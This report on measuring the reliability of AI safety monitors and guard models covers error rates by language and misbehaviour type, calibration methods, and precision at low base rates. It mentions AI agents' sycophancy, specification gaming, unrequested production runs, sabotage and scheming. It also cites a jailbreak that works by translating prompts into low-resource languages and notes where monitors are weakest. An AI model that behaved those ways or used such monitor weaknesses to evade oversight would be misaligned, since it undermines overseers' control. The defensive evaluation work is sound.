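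| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Three of the four monitors were best at detecting sycophancy. By miss rates alone, it looks like the hardest category for three of the four, because they flagged it less readily. Three monitors were weakest on specification gaming. Asking for quoted evidence didn't help much. GPT-4o-mini's misses on specification gaming fell from 18% to 5%, but its false alarms rose from 50% to 68%.

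Some of the safety-violation alarms counted as false may be correct. For the question-answering tasks, Yang and colleagues took pairs of replies from a dataset of human preferences and used the annotators' preferences to decide which reply was harmless, but people can prefer the less harmful of two harmful replies.

Breaking results down by kind of misbehaviour also shows how training a monitor on one kind affects its performance on others. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on safety violations in code. Its miss rate on those violations fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. A developer who tested the monitor only on safety violations would have found it nearly perfect.

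### Languages and dialects

The most detailed recent comparison across languages is by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They ran five open moderation systems on hate-speech tests in eleven languages. The harmful cases were hateful statements without slurs or insults, and the harmless ones were look-alikes, such as posts that quote hate speech in order to criticise it. Here are the miss and false-alarm rates for three of the systems in five of the languages:

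| Language | Keyword list | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% / 53% | 9% / 26% | 1% / 61% |
| Spanish | 63% / 37% | 9% / 31% | 4% / 64% |
| Polish | 85% / 14% | 19% / 31% | 3% / 64% |
| Arabic | 100% / 4% | 63% / 29% | 16% / 69% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 100% / 0% | 77% / 20% | 40% / 57% |

All three systems had their lowest false-alarm rate in Hindi, but they also missed most of the hate there, or at least more of it than in English. A report that gave only false-alarm rates would wrongly make Hindi speakers look the best treated.

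Increasing model size improved performance much more in some languages than in others. The average AUROC across nine languages rose from 0.65 with the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the 8-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Individual native speakers had balanced accuracies of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the cases were readable.

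Language is usually known in advance, so each language can have its own threshold. This would help with one of the other systems, a toxicity classifier whose typical score for a harmless case ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. But its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language, so separate thresholds would make its errors more even across languages, but it would still be poor at telling toxic cases from harmless ones.

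The test sentences are artificial and deliberately difficult, and the guard models were designed to check requests to chatbots, not to detect hate speech on social media. Error rates in real use could be much lower. Sabadin and colleagues have ties to a company that sells systems of the kind they argue for, though they didn't test its products.

Large gaps between languages aren't inevitable. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for English and ten Indian languages whose F1 on user prompts is 0.89 in English and averages 0.88 in the others. But error rates can differ widely even when F1 scores are equal, as they did on R-Judge.

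The evidence on dialects is older and less complete. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that a widely used toxicity model still gives text in this dialect an average score 1.8 times that of text in standard English. This ratio compares scores, not error rates, and it would overstate the bias if the dialect sample contained more abuse.

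Other systems that shape AI models have similar problems. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, were 4% less accurate on average for African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of text in that dialect from training data. Neither result shows how often a current moderation system wrongly flags a harmless post.

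### Products

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms have to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. These are some of them:

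| Product | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96% | 99.96% |
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% (rounded) | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 98% | 94% |

YouTube's figures for user content imply that about 1.1% of items broke the rules, so a system that flagged nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed 48% of violations.

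The platforms calculated these figures themselves, and they may not have counted the same things. YouTube's detection rate is so low that an unusual definition seems at least as likely an explanation as a failure to moderate. TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but its figure for the second half was 91.8%. TikTok's moderation may have got worse, or the company may have changed what it measured.

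The rules also require a breakdown by language. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave a breakdown by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither kind. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages.

### Averages and the worst stratum

A developer with results for eleven languages will often want a single number. The usual choices are an average weighted by volume, an equally weighted average across strata, and the result for the worst stratum. A new system can do better than the old one on one of these measures and worse on another.

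The two versions of Qwen3Guard are a good example. Suppose 80% of hateful messages are in English, 1% in Arabic, 1% in Hindi and the rest spread evenly over the other eight languages. These weights are invented, but the miss rates come from Sabadin and colleagues.

| Summary of the miss rate | 0.6B version | 8B version |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by volume | 18% | 11% |
| Equal weight | 33% | 24% |
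| Worst language (Hindi) | 72% | 77% |

Both averages improve a lot, but the worst result doesn't improve. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on every kind of misbehaviour, the plain average of its six miss rates also improved, falling from 37% to 30%, but the worst rose from 60% to 78%.

The volume-weighted average is the right one for estimating how much harm gets through in total. For a miss rate, the weights should be each stratum's share of the *harmful* cases, which can differ greatly from its share of traffic. The equal-weight average keeps small strata visible, but it depends on how the developer draws the boundaries. Splitting English into British and American English, for example, would double English's weight relative to each other language.

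The worst stratum matters most when attackers can choose where to attack. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating harmful English prompts into languages with little training data raised their success rate against a widely used model from under 1% to 79%. An attacker with a translation tool can pick the language the monitor handles worst, however good its average is. The worst stratum is also the right measure if the developer owes every group of users a minimum level of protection.

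A bad result may also mean the cases were harder. In the French hate-speech test, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful, and their balanced accuracy was only 0.70, which all three guard models matched or beat. A developer should therefore compare the monitor's results with people's on each stratum before deciding that the monitor is at fault.

### Does enough slicing always find a bad group?

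One fair criticism of worst-group figures is that some group always comes last. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in every language. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst languages, and this gap is due entirely to chance.

| Cases per language | 2 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
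| 100 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

A permutation test can distinguish such gaps from real ones. The evaluator shuffles the results across languages thousands of times, which breaks any link between language and error, and records the gap after each shuffle. If the observed gap is larger than nearly all of these, chance is an unlikely explanation. Sabadin and colleagues shuffled whole groups of sentences built from the same template, because a classifier tends to get such sentences right or wrong together. Shuffling the sentences individually would have greatly underestimated the gaps in missed hate expected by chance.

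| System | Error | Observed gap | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | misses | 68.6 | 23.5 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | false alarms | 11.2 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
| PolyGuard | misses | 39.3 | 12.7 | below 0.001 |
| PolyGuard | false alarms | 12.3 | 12.6 | 0.50 |

The objection holds for false alarms but not for misses. It also undermines Sabadin and colleagues' own claim that, Hindi aside, PolyGuard both silences Arabic speakers most and protects them least. The high miss rate in Arabic is well supported, but the languages' false-alarm rates differ by no more than chance would produce, so Arabic's top ranking for false alarms may mean nothing.

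The more common bootstrap interval, which resamples the cases and recalculates the gap, doesn't solve the problem. In the simulations, 95% intervals contained a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time. When the true gap was zero, they never contained it, because the difference between the highest and lowest rates can't be negative.

The permutation test covers only one way of dividing the data. A developer who also divides it by product, tool, session length and so on is more likely to find a gap by chance. With ten independent divisions that make no real difference, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Choosing the strata before seeing the results limits these chance findings, but it rules out discovering a problem nobody expected. A developer who finds an unexpected gap can test that group again on new cases, where a result that was only bad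 luck should move back towards the average.

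## Calibration across subgroups

A monitor's probabilities can match observed frequencies overall and still be badly wrong in every setting where people use it. Measuring calibration separately for each setting reveals such errors, but each setting has fewer cases, so chance makes calibration look worse than it is.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram compares stated probabilities with what happened. The evaluator groups the cases into bins by probability and plots each bin's average probability against the share of its cases in which the event occurred. For a perfectly calibrated system, every point lies on the diagonal.

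Papers on classifiers usually plot confidence instead, which is the probability a model gives to its own answer. If a classifier gives a prompt a 10% chance of being harmful, it answers "harmless" with 90% confidence, and about 90% of such answers should be right. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

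Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 70% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 500 | 85% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.07. The reliability term in Murphy's decomposition is similar but uses squared gaps.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and merging bins can never raise it. With all 1,000 answers in a single bin, average confidence is 83.5% and accuracy is 80.5%, so the ECE drops to 0.03. The model's underconfidence at 60% cancels some of its overconfidence at 95%.

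Very small bins make calibration look worse than it is, as they do in Murphy's decomposition. If a perfectly calibrated model is always 80% confident, chance alone makes its accuracy differ from 80% by an average of about 7 percentage points with 20 answers per bin, compared with about 2 points with 200. A language or product with few answers can therefore look worse calibrated than one with many, even when the model is equally well calibrated on both.

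Evaluators can use bins of equal width or bins with equal numbers of cases. If a model is nearly always close to 100% confident, equal-width bins can leave almost all answers in the top bin. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) recommends also looking at the distribution of confidence, because if a model is equally confident about everything, its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to check, even if its ECE is low.

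### Perfect overall, wrong in each setting

Suppose a monitor assigns a 20% probability of harm to each of 1,000 chats and 1,000 agent sessions, and 20 of the chats and 380 of the sessions are actually harmful.

| | Stated probability | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Agent sessions | 20% | 38% | 18 points |
| All | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The pooled ECE is zero, but the probabilities lead to bad decisions in both settings. A developer who reviews every case to which the monitor assigns at least a 10% chance of harm would read all 1,000 chats to find 20 harmful ones. A developer with a 30% threshold would skip the agent sessions and miss 380 harmful ones. If the monitor had assigned 2% to chats and 38% to sessions, both developers would have reviewed only the sessions.

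Probabilities that are calibrated in every setting are also calibrated overall. If cases given a 20% probability turn out positive 20% of the time in each setting, they also do so 20% of the time in the pooled data. With the same bins throughout, the pooled ECE is never higher than the average of the settings' ECEs, weighted by their numbers of cases.

### The 2024 audit of guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Guard models are language models trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

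WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across datasets. The original Llama Guard ranged from 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data to 68.1% on HarmBench. Every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so the 68.1% mainly means that Llama Guard labeled many of them safe with high confidence.

Calibration also varied with the model whose replies the guard checked. WildGuard's ECE was 9% on replies from Qwen and 37% on replies from Koala. Both figures come from one dataset split ten ways, so chance probably contributed to the difference.

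Liu and colleagues then tried temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides them by a number T and converts the result back. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. With T = 3, for example, 99% becomes 82%.

Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature (T) for each guard on XSTest, a small dataset, and applied it to the other datasets. Llama Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest but rose from 9.0% to 12.0% on OpenAI's data. On average, the guards' ECE on prompts barely changed. On replies, eight of the nine guards improved by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while MD-Judge, the best calibrated of them, got worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is effective, but these gains are small for models with average ECEs between 11% and 29%.

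Fine-tuning can improve calibration much more. Yaldiz and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation data. Training directly on the correct answers reduced ECE from 16–24% to 4–5% on the remaining prompts, and from 15–23% to 7–12% on XSTest, which they didn't train on. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for reasoning to a correct answer, gave slightly higher accuracy in most tests but left ECE at 11–12% on the remaining prompts and 12–20% on XSTest. They explain that the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the model gives that answer a probability close to 100%. The same problem could affect any monitor that reasons before it answers.

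### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares general-purpose models and guard models on the same content. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, which cover harmful prompts and replies, jailbreaks, toxic dialogue, statements about social groups and everyday moral judgements. About half of the items are harmful, so a model can't score well by flagging everything.

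Hu tested six general-purpose models, none of them recent, and ranked five. Qwen2.5-32B is unranked because Hu ran it at different numerical precisions on different benchmarks.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Pooled ECE | Average ECE of the seven benchmarks | Pooled ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.051 |
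| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.202 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.172 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.370 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.131 | 0.038 |

Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones but still had the lowest pooled ECE of the ranked models. ECE measures whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies, so a model can have a low ECE and still miss many harmful items.

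OLMo's lead also depends on pooling the benchmarks. Its ECE was 0.039 on one benchmark but 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful items. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, its ECE is 0.172, about the same as Gemma's. The pooled ECE can be lower than this average because errors in opposite directions on different benchmarks cancel, and because chance raises ECE on sets of only 200 items.

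Hu found that all six models were overconfident and that temperature scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half. Both halves came from the same seven benchmarks, which probably explains why the gains were much larger than those of Liu and colleagues, who mostly tested on datasets they hadn't used for fitting.

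Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 50%, so every answer stays the same and Llama still flags 85% of harmless items. It also keeps the probabilities in the same order, so a model's AUROC doesn't change and reviewers who check its least confident answers would check the same ones. If they checked the least confident half, the error rate on the rest would fall from 17% to 8% for Gemma but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo, the smallest improvement of the six models.

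The four guard models had false-alarm rates of 4% to 19%, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. These figures exclude the moral-judgement benchmark. The guard models were also better calibrated, with ECEs of 0.08 to 0.18 compared with 0.21, though two of them had trained on data that overlaps with the test. Miss rates varied much more. WildGuard missed 11% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm.

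Much of these models' apparent caution or permissiveness was a tendency to choose one answer letter over the other. In the main test, A meant "flag" and B meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters on three benchmarks, Llama's average false-alarm rate fell from 88% to 37%. On moral judgements, the swap cut OLMo's miss rate from 80% to 2% but raised its false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%.

### Errors split by true label

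Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. OLMo's is 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones, while Llama's is 0.030 and 0.730. This looks like a breakdown by subgroup, but even a perfectly calibrated classifier would do badly on it. Suppose one correctly gives 100 prompts an 80% chance of being harmful and therefore flags them all:

| True label | Prompts | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
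|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
| Harmless | 20 | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| All | 100 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The classifier doesn't have access to the true label when it outputs a probability, so calibration is a fair requirement only for groups that someone could identify beforehand, such as languages or products. Hu uses the split by true label to show which kind of error each model makes, but the miss and false-alarm rates show this more directly.

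*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same point with rain forecasts. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The mayor of A complains that, on sunny days, the forecaster had given her city a much higher chance of rain than B. But nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance.

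### Apollo's severity scores

Many monitors rate how serious an incident is instead of how likely it is. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 language models on 2,904 records of coding agents. Apollo, which builds monitors for AI agents, had inserted five kinds of failure: exposed passwords and keys, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and other safety or security problems. The models scored each record from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic).

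Apollo uses "calibration" to mean agreement with reference scores, so the results include no probabilities or ECE. The models differed widely in how severely they judged, as in these two examples:

| What the agent did | Reference | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a production pipeline when asked only to fix a bug and write tests | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
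| Saved a website token that is public by design in a configuration file | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

If scores of 7 or more trigger an alert, GPT-5.5 raises an alert in both cases and the other three models raise none. A threshold of 5 would make Opus and Gemini correct in both cases. No threshold would do the same for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, because each gave the two cases the same score.

The best single model, Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. Averaging its scores with GPT-5.5's raised the correlation to 0.91, with an average error of 0.85 points. Apollo found that averaging different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, because repetition cancels a model's random errors but not its bias.

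The pooled results don't show the differences between kinds of failure. A single model's average error varied by up to 0.9 points across the five kinds, and its rank correlation by up to 0.15. Most models did worst on ignored instructions. A developer could correct for these differences by setting a separate threshold for each kind, because Apollo told each model which kind to look for and supplied a separate scoring guide. This isn't possible for a monitor that looks for everything at once.

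The reference scores also came from language models, although these were told which failure Apollo had inserted. Apollo's staff checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with the reference scores in 99. If the reference models and the monitors share a bias, some monitors could still look better than they are.

### Why equal calibration means unequal errors

In 2016, journalists reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. They considered three conditions:

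- the scores are calibrated within each group
- people who go on to reoffend have the same average score in each group
- people who don't reoffend have the same average score in each group

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect.

A short calculation shows why. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its positive cases and y the average score of its negative cases. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate:

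b × x + (1 − b) × y = b

Solving for y gives

y = (1 − x) × b / (1 − b)

If a score is calibrated in two groups with different base rates, and positive cases have the same average score in both groups, then negative cases must have different average scores. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every positive case scores 1 and every negative case scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that calibration and equal average scores for both classes can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

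The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in 2017. It follows from the definitions of the rates:

false-alarm rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a monitor has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both chat and agent work, and each setting has 10,000 cases:

| | Chat | Agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 30% |
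| Harmful cases | 100 | 3,000 |
| Hits | 80 | 2,400 |
| False alarms | 20 | 600 |
| Harmless cases | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 8.6% |

The monitor is over 40 times as likely to flag a harmless agent session as a harmless chat, although its precision is 80% in both settings. A difference in false-alarm rates therefore doesn't by itself show that a monitor works worse in one setting. Raising the false-alarm rate in chat to 8.6% would match the rate in agent sessions, but if the number of harmful chats caught stayed the same, precision in chat would fall from 80% to 9%.

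The difference matters more when the groups are made up of people. In Borkan and colleagues' online comments, 28% of those that mention homosexuality are harmful, compared with 8% overall. At these base rates, a classifier with the same precision and miss rate as this monitor would wrongly flag about 8% of harmless comments that mention homosexuality, but under 2% of harmless comments overall. Better calibration doesn't remove this gap. The developer has to decide whether it is more important for flags to be equally reliable across groups or for harmless users to face the same risk of being wrongly flagged, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation.

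### Multicalibration

Calibration within a few large groups is still a weak requirement. A bank could give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average repayment rate. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community but unfair to its creditworthy members.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement, multicalibration. The developer chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. Within each group, among cases given the same probability, the true average outcome must be within α of that probability. The formal definition exempts a small share of cases.

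The collection needs to include combinations of characteristics. Suppose a monitor states 20% for every case, and the true rates in four equally large groups are:

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 10% | 30% |
| Agent work | 30% | 10% |

Each row and each column averages 20%, so the monitor is perfectly calibrated for both settings and both language groups. It is still off by 10 points in all four combinations.

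The correction loop works on an existing system's probabilities:

1. Look for a group in the collection and a stated probability whose observed frequency differs from it by more than α.
2. Shift the stated probability of those cases to the observed frequency.
3. Repeat until there are no such differences left.

The loop has to repeat because correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it. It eventually stops because shifting a share w of all cases by a gap g lowers the Brier score by w × g², and the score can't go below zero. In the earlier example with chats and agent sessions, lowering the chats from 20% to 2% reduces the score by 0.5 × 0.18² = 0.016, and raising the sessions to 38% reduces it by the same amount. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that these corrections need not make a system less accurate, whereas forcing equal false-alarm rates can.

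The loop needs labelled data, and too little of it would lead to corrections for random variation. A simple upper limit on the number of labelled cases needed grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α⁶ × γ⁶)

where γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improve on this limit, so it greatly overstates what a developer would need, but it shows what makes the problem hard. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 only triples the requirement, while halving the tolerance or the smallest group's size multiplies it by 64. For a rough practical guide, estimating a frequency of about 20% to within 5 points takes around 250 cases for each combination of group and stated probability.

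The guarantee covers only groups that the developer included and can identify from the available data. It also assumes the labels are correct, so a classifier can meet it even if annotators label one dialect more harshly than another.

### Corrections by setting or by verdict

Most developers will have enough labels only for a simpler correction in each setting.

| Correction | Effect | Main weakness |
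|---|---|---|
| One threshold per setting | Changes which cases draw a flag | The stated probabilities stay wrong |
| One temperature per setting | Moves probabilities towards or away from 50% | Can't make a monitor less suspicious across the board |
| One temperature and one shift per setting | Also moves all log-odds up or down | Misses errors in smaller groups within the setting |
| Multicalibration | Corrects every group in the collection | Needs the most data |

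A separate threshold for each setting is enough if the developer uses only the flags. If the probabilities are calibrated in every setting, a single threshold works for all of them, as long as the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm don't vary between settings.

Temperature alone may not correct the monitor's scores on chats, where only 2% of those scored at 20% were harmful. A temperature of 0.36 turns 20% into 2%, but it also raises 60% to 76%, so the highest-scoring chats get even higher scores. Lowering the log-odds by 2.5 also turns 20% into 2%, but it reduces 60% to 11%. This shift is more plausible if the monitor's main error is overestimating how common harm is in chats.

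The same correction helps when harmful cases are more common in a test than in real traffic. If a classifier is calibrated on a balanced test like Safety-Flag and only 1% of real cases are harmful, a predicted 80% chance of harm should become about 4%, provided that each class looks the same in real traffic as in the test. Such corrections keep the ranking within each setting but can change the order of cases from different settings, which matters when those cases share a review queue.

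Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, instead apply separate corrections to "safe" verdicts, whose errors are missed harms, and "unsafe" verdicts, whose errors are false alarms. For each type of verdict, they train a probe on the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that a verdict is wrong, and they reverse the verdict if that chance exceeds 50%.

They show that if two groups receive the same score but differ in how often their verdicts are right, the best shared correction is off for each group by

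the other group's share × the difference between the two rates

Suppose 90% of the cases with a certain score have "safe" verdicts and 10% have "unsafe" verdicts, and the "safe" verdicts are right 95% of the time and the "unsafe" ones 60% of the time. A shared correction gives every verdict a 91.5% chance of being right. This is 3.5 points too low for the "safe" verdicts and 31.5 points too high for the "unsafe" ones, so the smaller group has the larger error. The formula also applies to settings, where the 18-point errors for chats and agent sessions are 0.5 × 36.

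Sandoval and Topcu tested three guard models on two datasets. In all six combinations, the method raised agreement with the developer's policy, as judged by a language model, by 1.3 to 13.3 points. It caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the guards had passed, but in three combinations it also blocked more safe items. The benefit came from using a separate probe for each verdict. Adding separate calibration changed average agreement by less than 0.03 points, so the experiments don't show that calibrating each verdict separately is worthwhile.

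The probes' ECE was only 0.011 to 0.014, but the test data came from the same datasets as the training data. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran a harder test of a similar idea. They trained models to estimate whether a guard's verdict was right, and tested them on each of 13 datasets after leaving that dataset out of training. Before recalibration, the lowest average ECE of any model was 0.206. The same model had an AUROC of 0.78 at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, so its estimates were still useful for choosing which verdicts to check. Faulkner and colleagues advise against using such estimates to judge how accurate a guard is in production.

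A correction therefore needs fresh labels when the traffic changes. Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 such changes by adding a new category of harm to the traffic of one guard model. In 79 of them, retraining the probes kept the detection and false-alarm rates from worsening by more than five points, using a median of 600 new labels. In the other 21, the label budget ran out before retraining met this limit, and the procedure's next step would be to retrain the guard model itself.

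## Rare harms, false alarms and the cost of errors

Test sets often contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones, because measuring a detection rate takes plenty of harmful cases. In real use, harm may turn up once in 1,000 cases or less. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful cases and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. These are its results on 100,000 cases:

| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
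|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The monitor is the same in every row. The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before it × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Here the ratio in brackets is 90, so if one case in 1,000 is harmful, a flag raises the odds that a case is harmful from 1:999 to 90:999, a probability of 8.3%.

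Lowering the false-alarm rate usually improves precision more than raising the detection rate does. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, catching every harmful case would raise this monitor's precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while halving its false alarms would raise it to 15.3%. On *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, GPT-5.1 detects more of the bad references than Gemini 2.5 Flash. But if 2% of references were bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

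*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows that a defence needs a lower false alarm rate to stay precise when attacks are rarer. If 1% of interactions are attacks, a defence that stops 90% of them and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6%. If only 0.1% are attacks, it can wrongly interrupt only 0.1% of harmless interactions to keep roughly the same precision. The paper also suggests checking only important decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of cases.

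Human reviewers can also raise mostly false alarms when harm is rare. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors gave at least a 50% chance of sabotage to 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 benign ones. Their precision was 64% on the test, but it would be 1.6% if 1% of assignments were sabotaged. In 10,000 assignments, they would then flag 55 sabotaged ones and 3,435 benign ones. The study warns that this assumes the auditors' behaviour stays the same, and they might well flag fewer assignments if they expected sabotage to be rare.

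*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) checked the formula on one detector and three pools of data linked to US economic announcements. The average precision was 95.5% on two pools in which 100% and 82% of cases were positive. On the third, where 10.5% were positive, the average precision was 18.3%, close to the formula's 17.7%. The formula used that pool's own base rate and detection rate, which a developer wouldn't know before deployment, so the match confirms the arithmetic more than the ability to forecast precision.

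Precision can therefore be poor in use despite a good score on a balanced test. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well monitors can predict from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps whether it will later do something unethical. Its 1,000 records are half ethical and half unethical, but the paper also calculates precision at a base rate of 8%. The Qwen models below answered without reasoning first.

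| Monitor | F1, balanced test | Miss rate | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.84 | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.80 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 32% | 45% |

Gemma has the highest F1 of the four but the lowest precision. A monitor counts as informative in the benchmark if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and has a precision of at least 70%, and no monitor tested met both conditions. The 8% is an estimate of how many user queries are malicious, which the paper describes as only a proxy for how often models misbehave. GPT-5.4 had perfect precision because it raised no false alarms in the test. But a test of this size could easily miss a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would lower GPT-5.4's precision to 41% if one case in 1,000 were harmful.

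### Low false-alarm rates and partial AUROC

A developer can set the threshold to produce the highest false-alarm rate that reviewers could handle, then report the detection rate at that threshold. For example, Karne compared safeguards that were each set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, the attention probe detected fewer of the indirectly worded harmful requests than gpt-oss-safeguard, although the probe had a higher AUROC.

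Such reversals happen because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Rates above 50%, which no review team would accept, make up half of that range, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth.

Partial AUROC averages a monitor's detection rate over low false-alarm rates only. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, used it to evaluate monitors for scheming, which is when an AI agent deceives people while pursuing its own goals. They took the area under the curve for false-alarm rates from 0% to 20% and divided it by 0.2, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one 0.1. Two monitors they had selected on artificial data scored 0.853 and 0.866 on 7,500 more realistic records, which means their detection rates averaged about 85% and 87% over that range.

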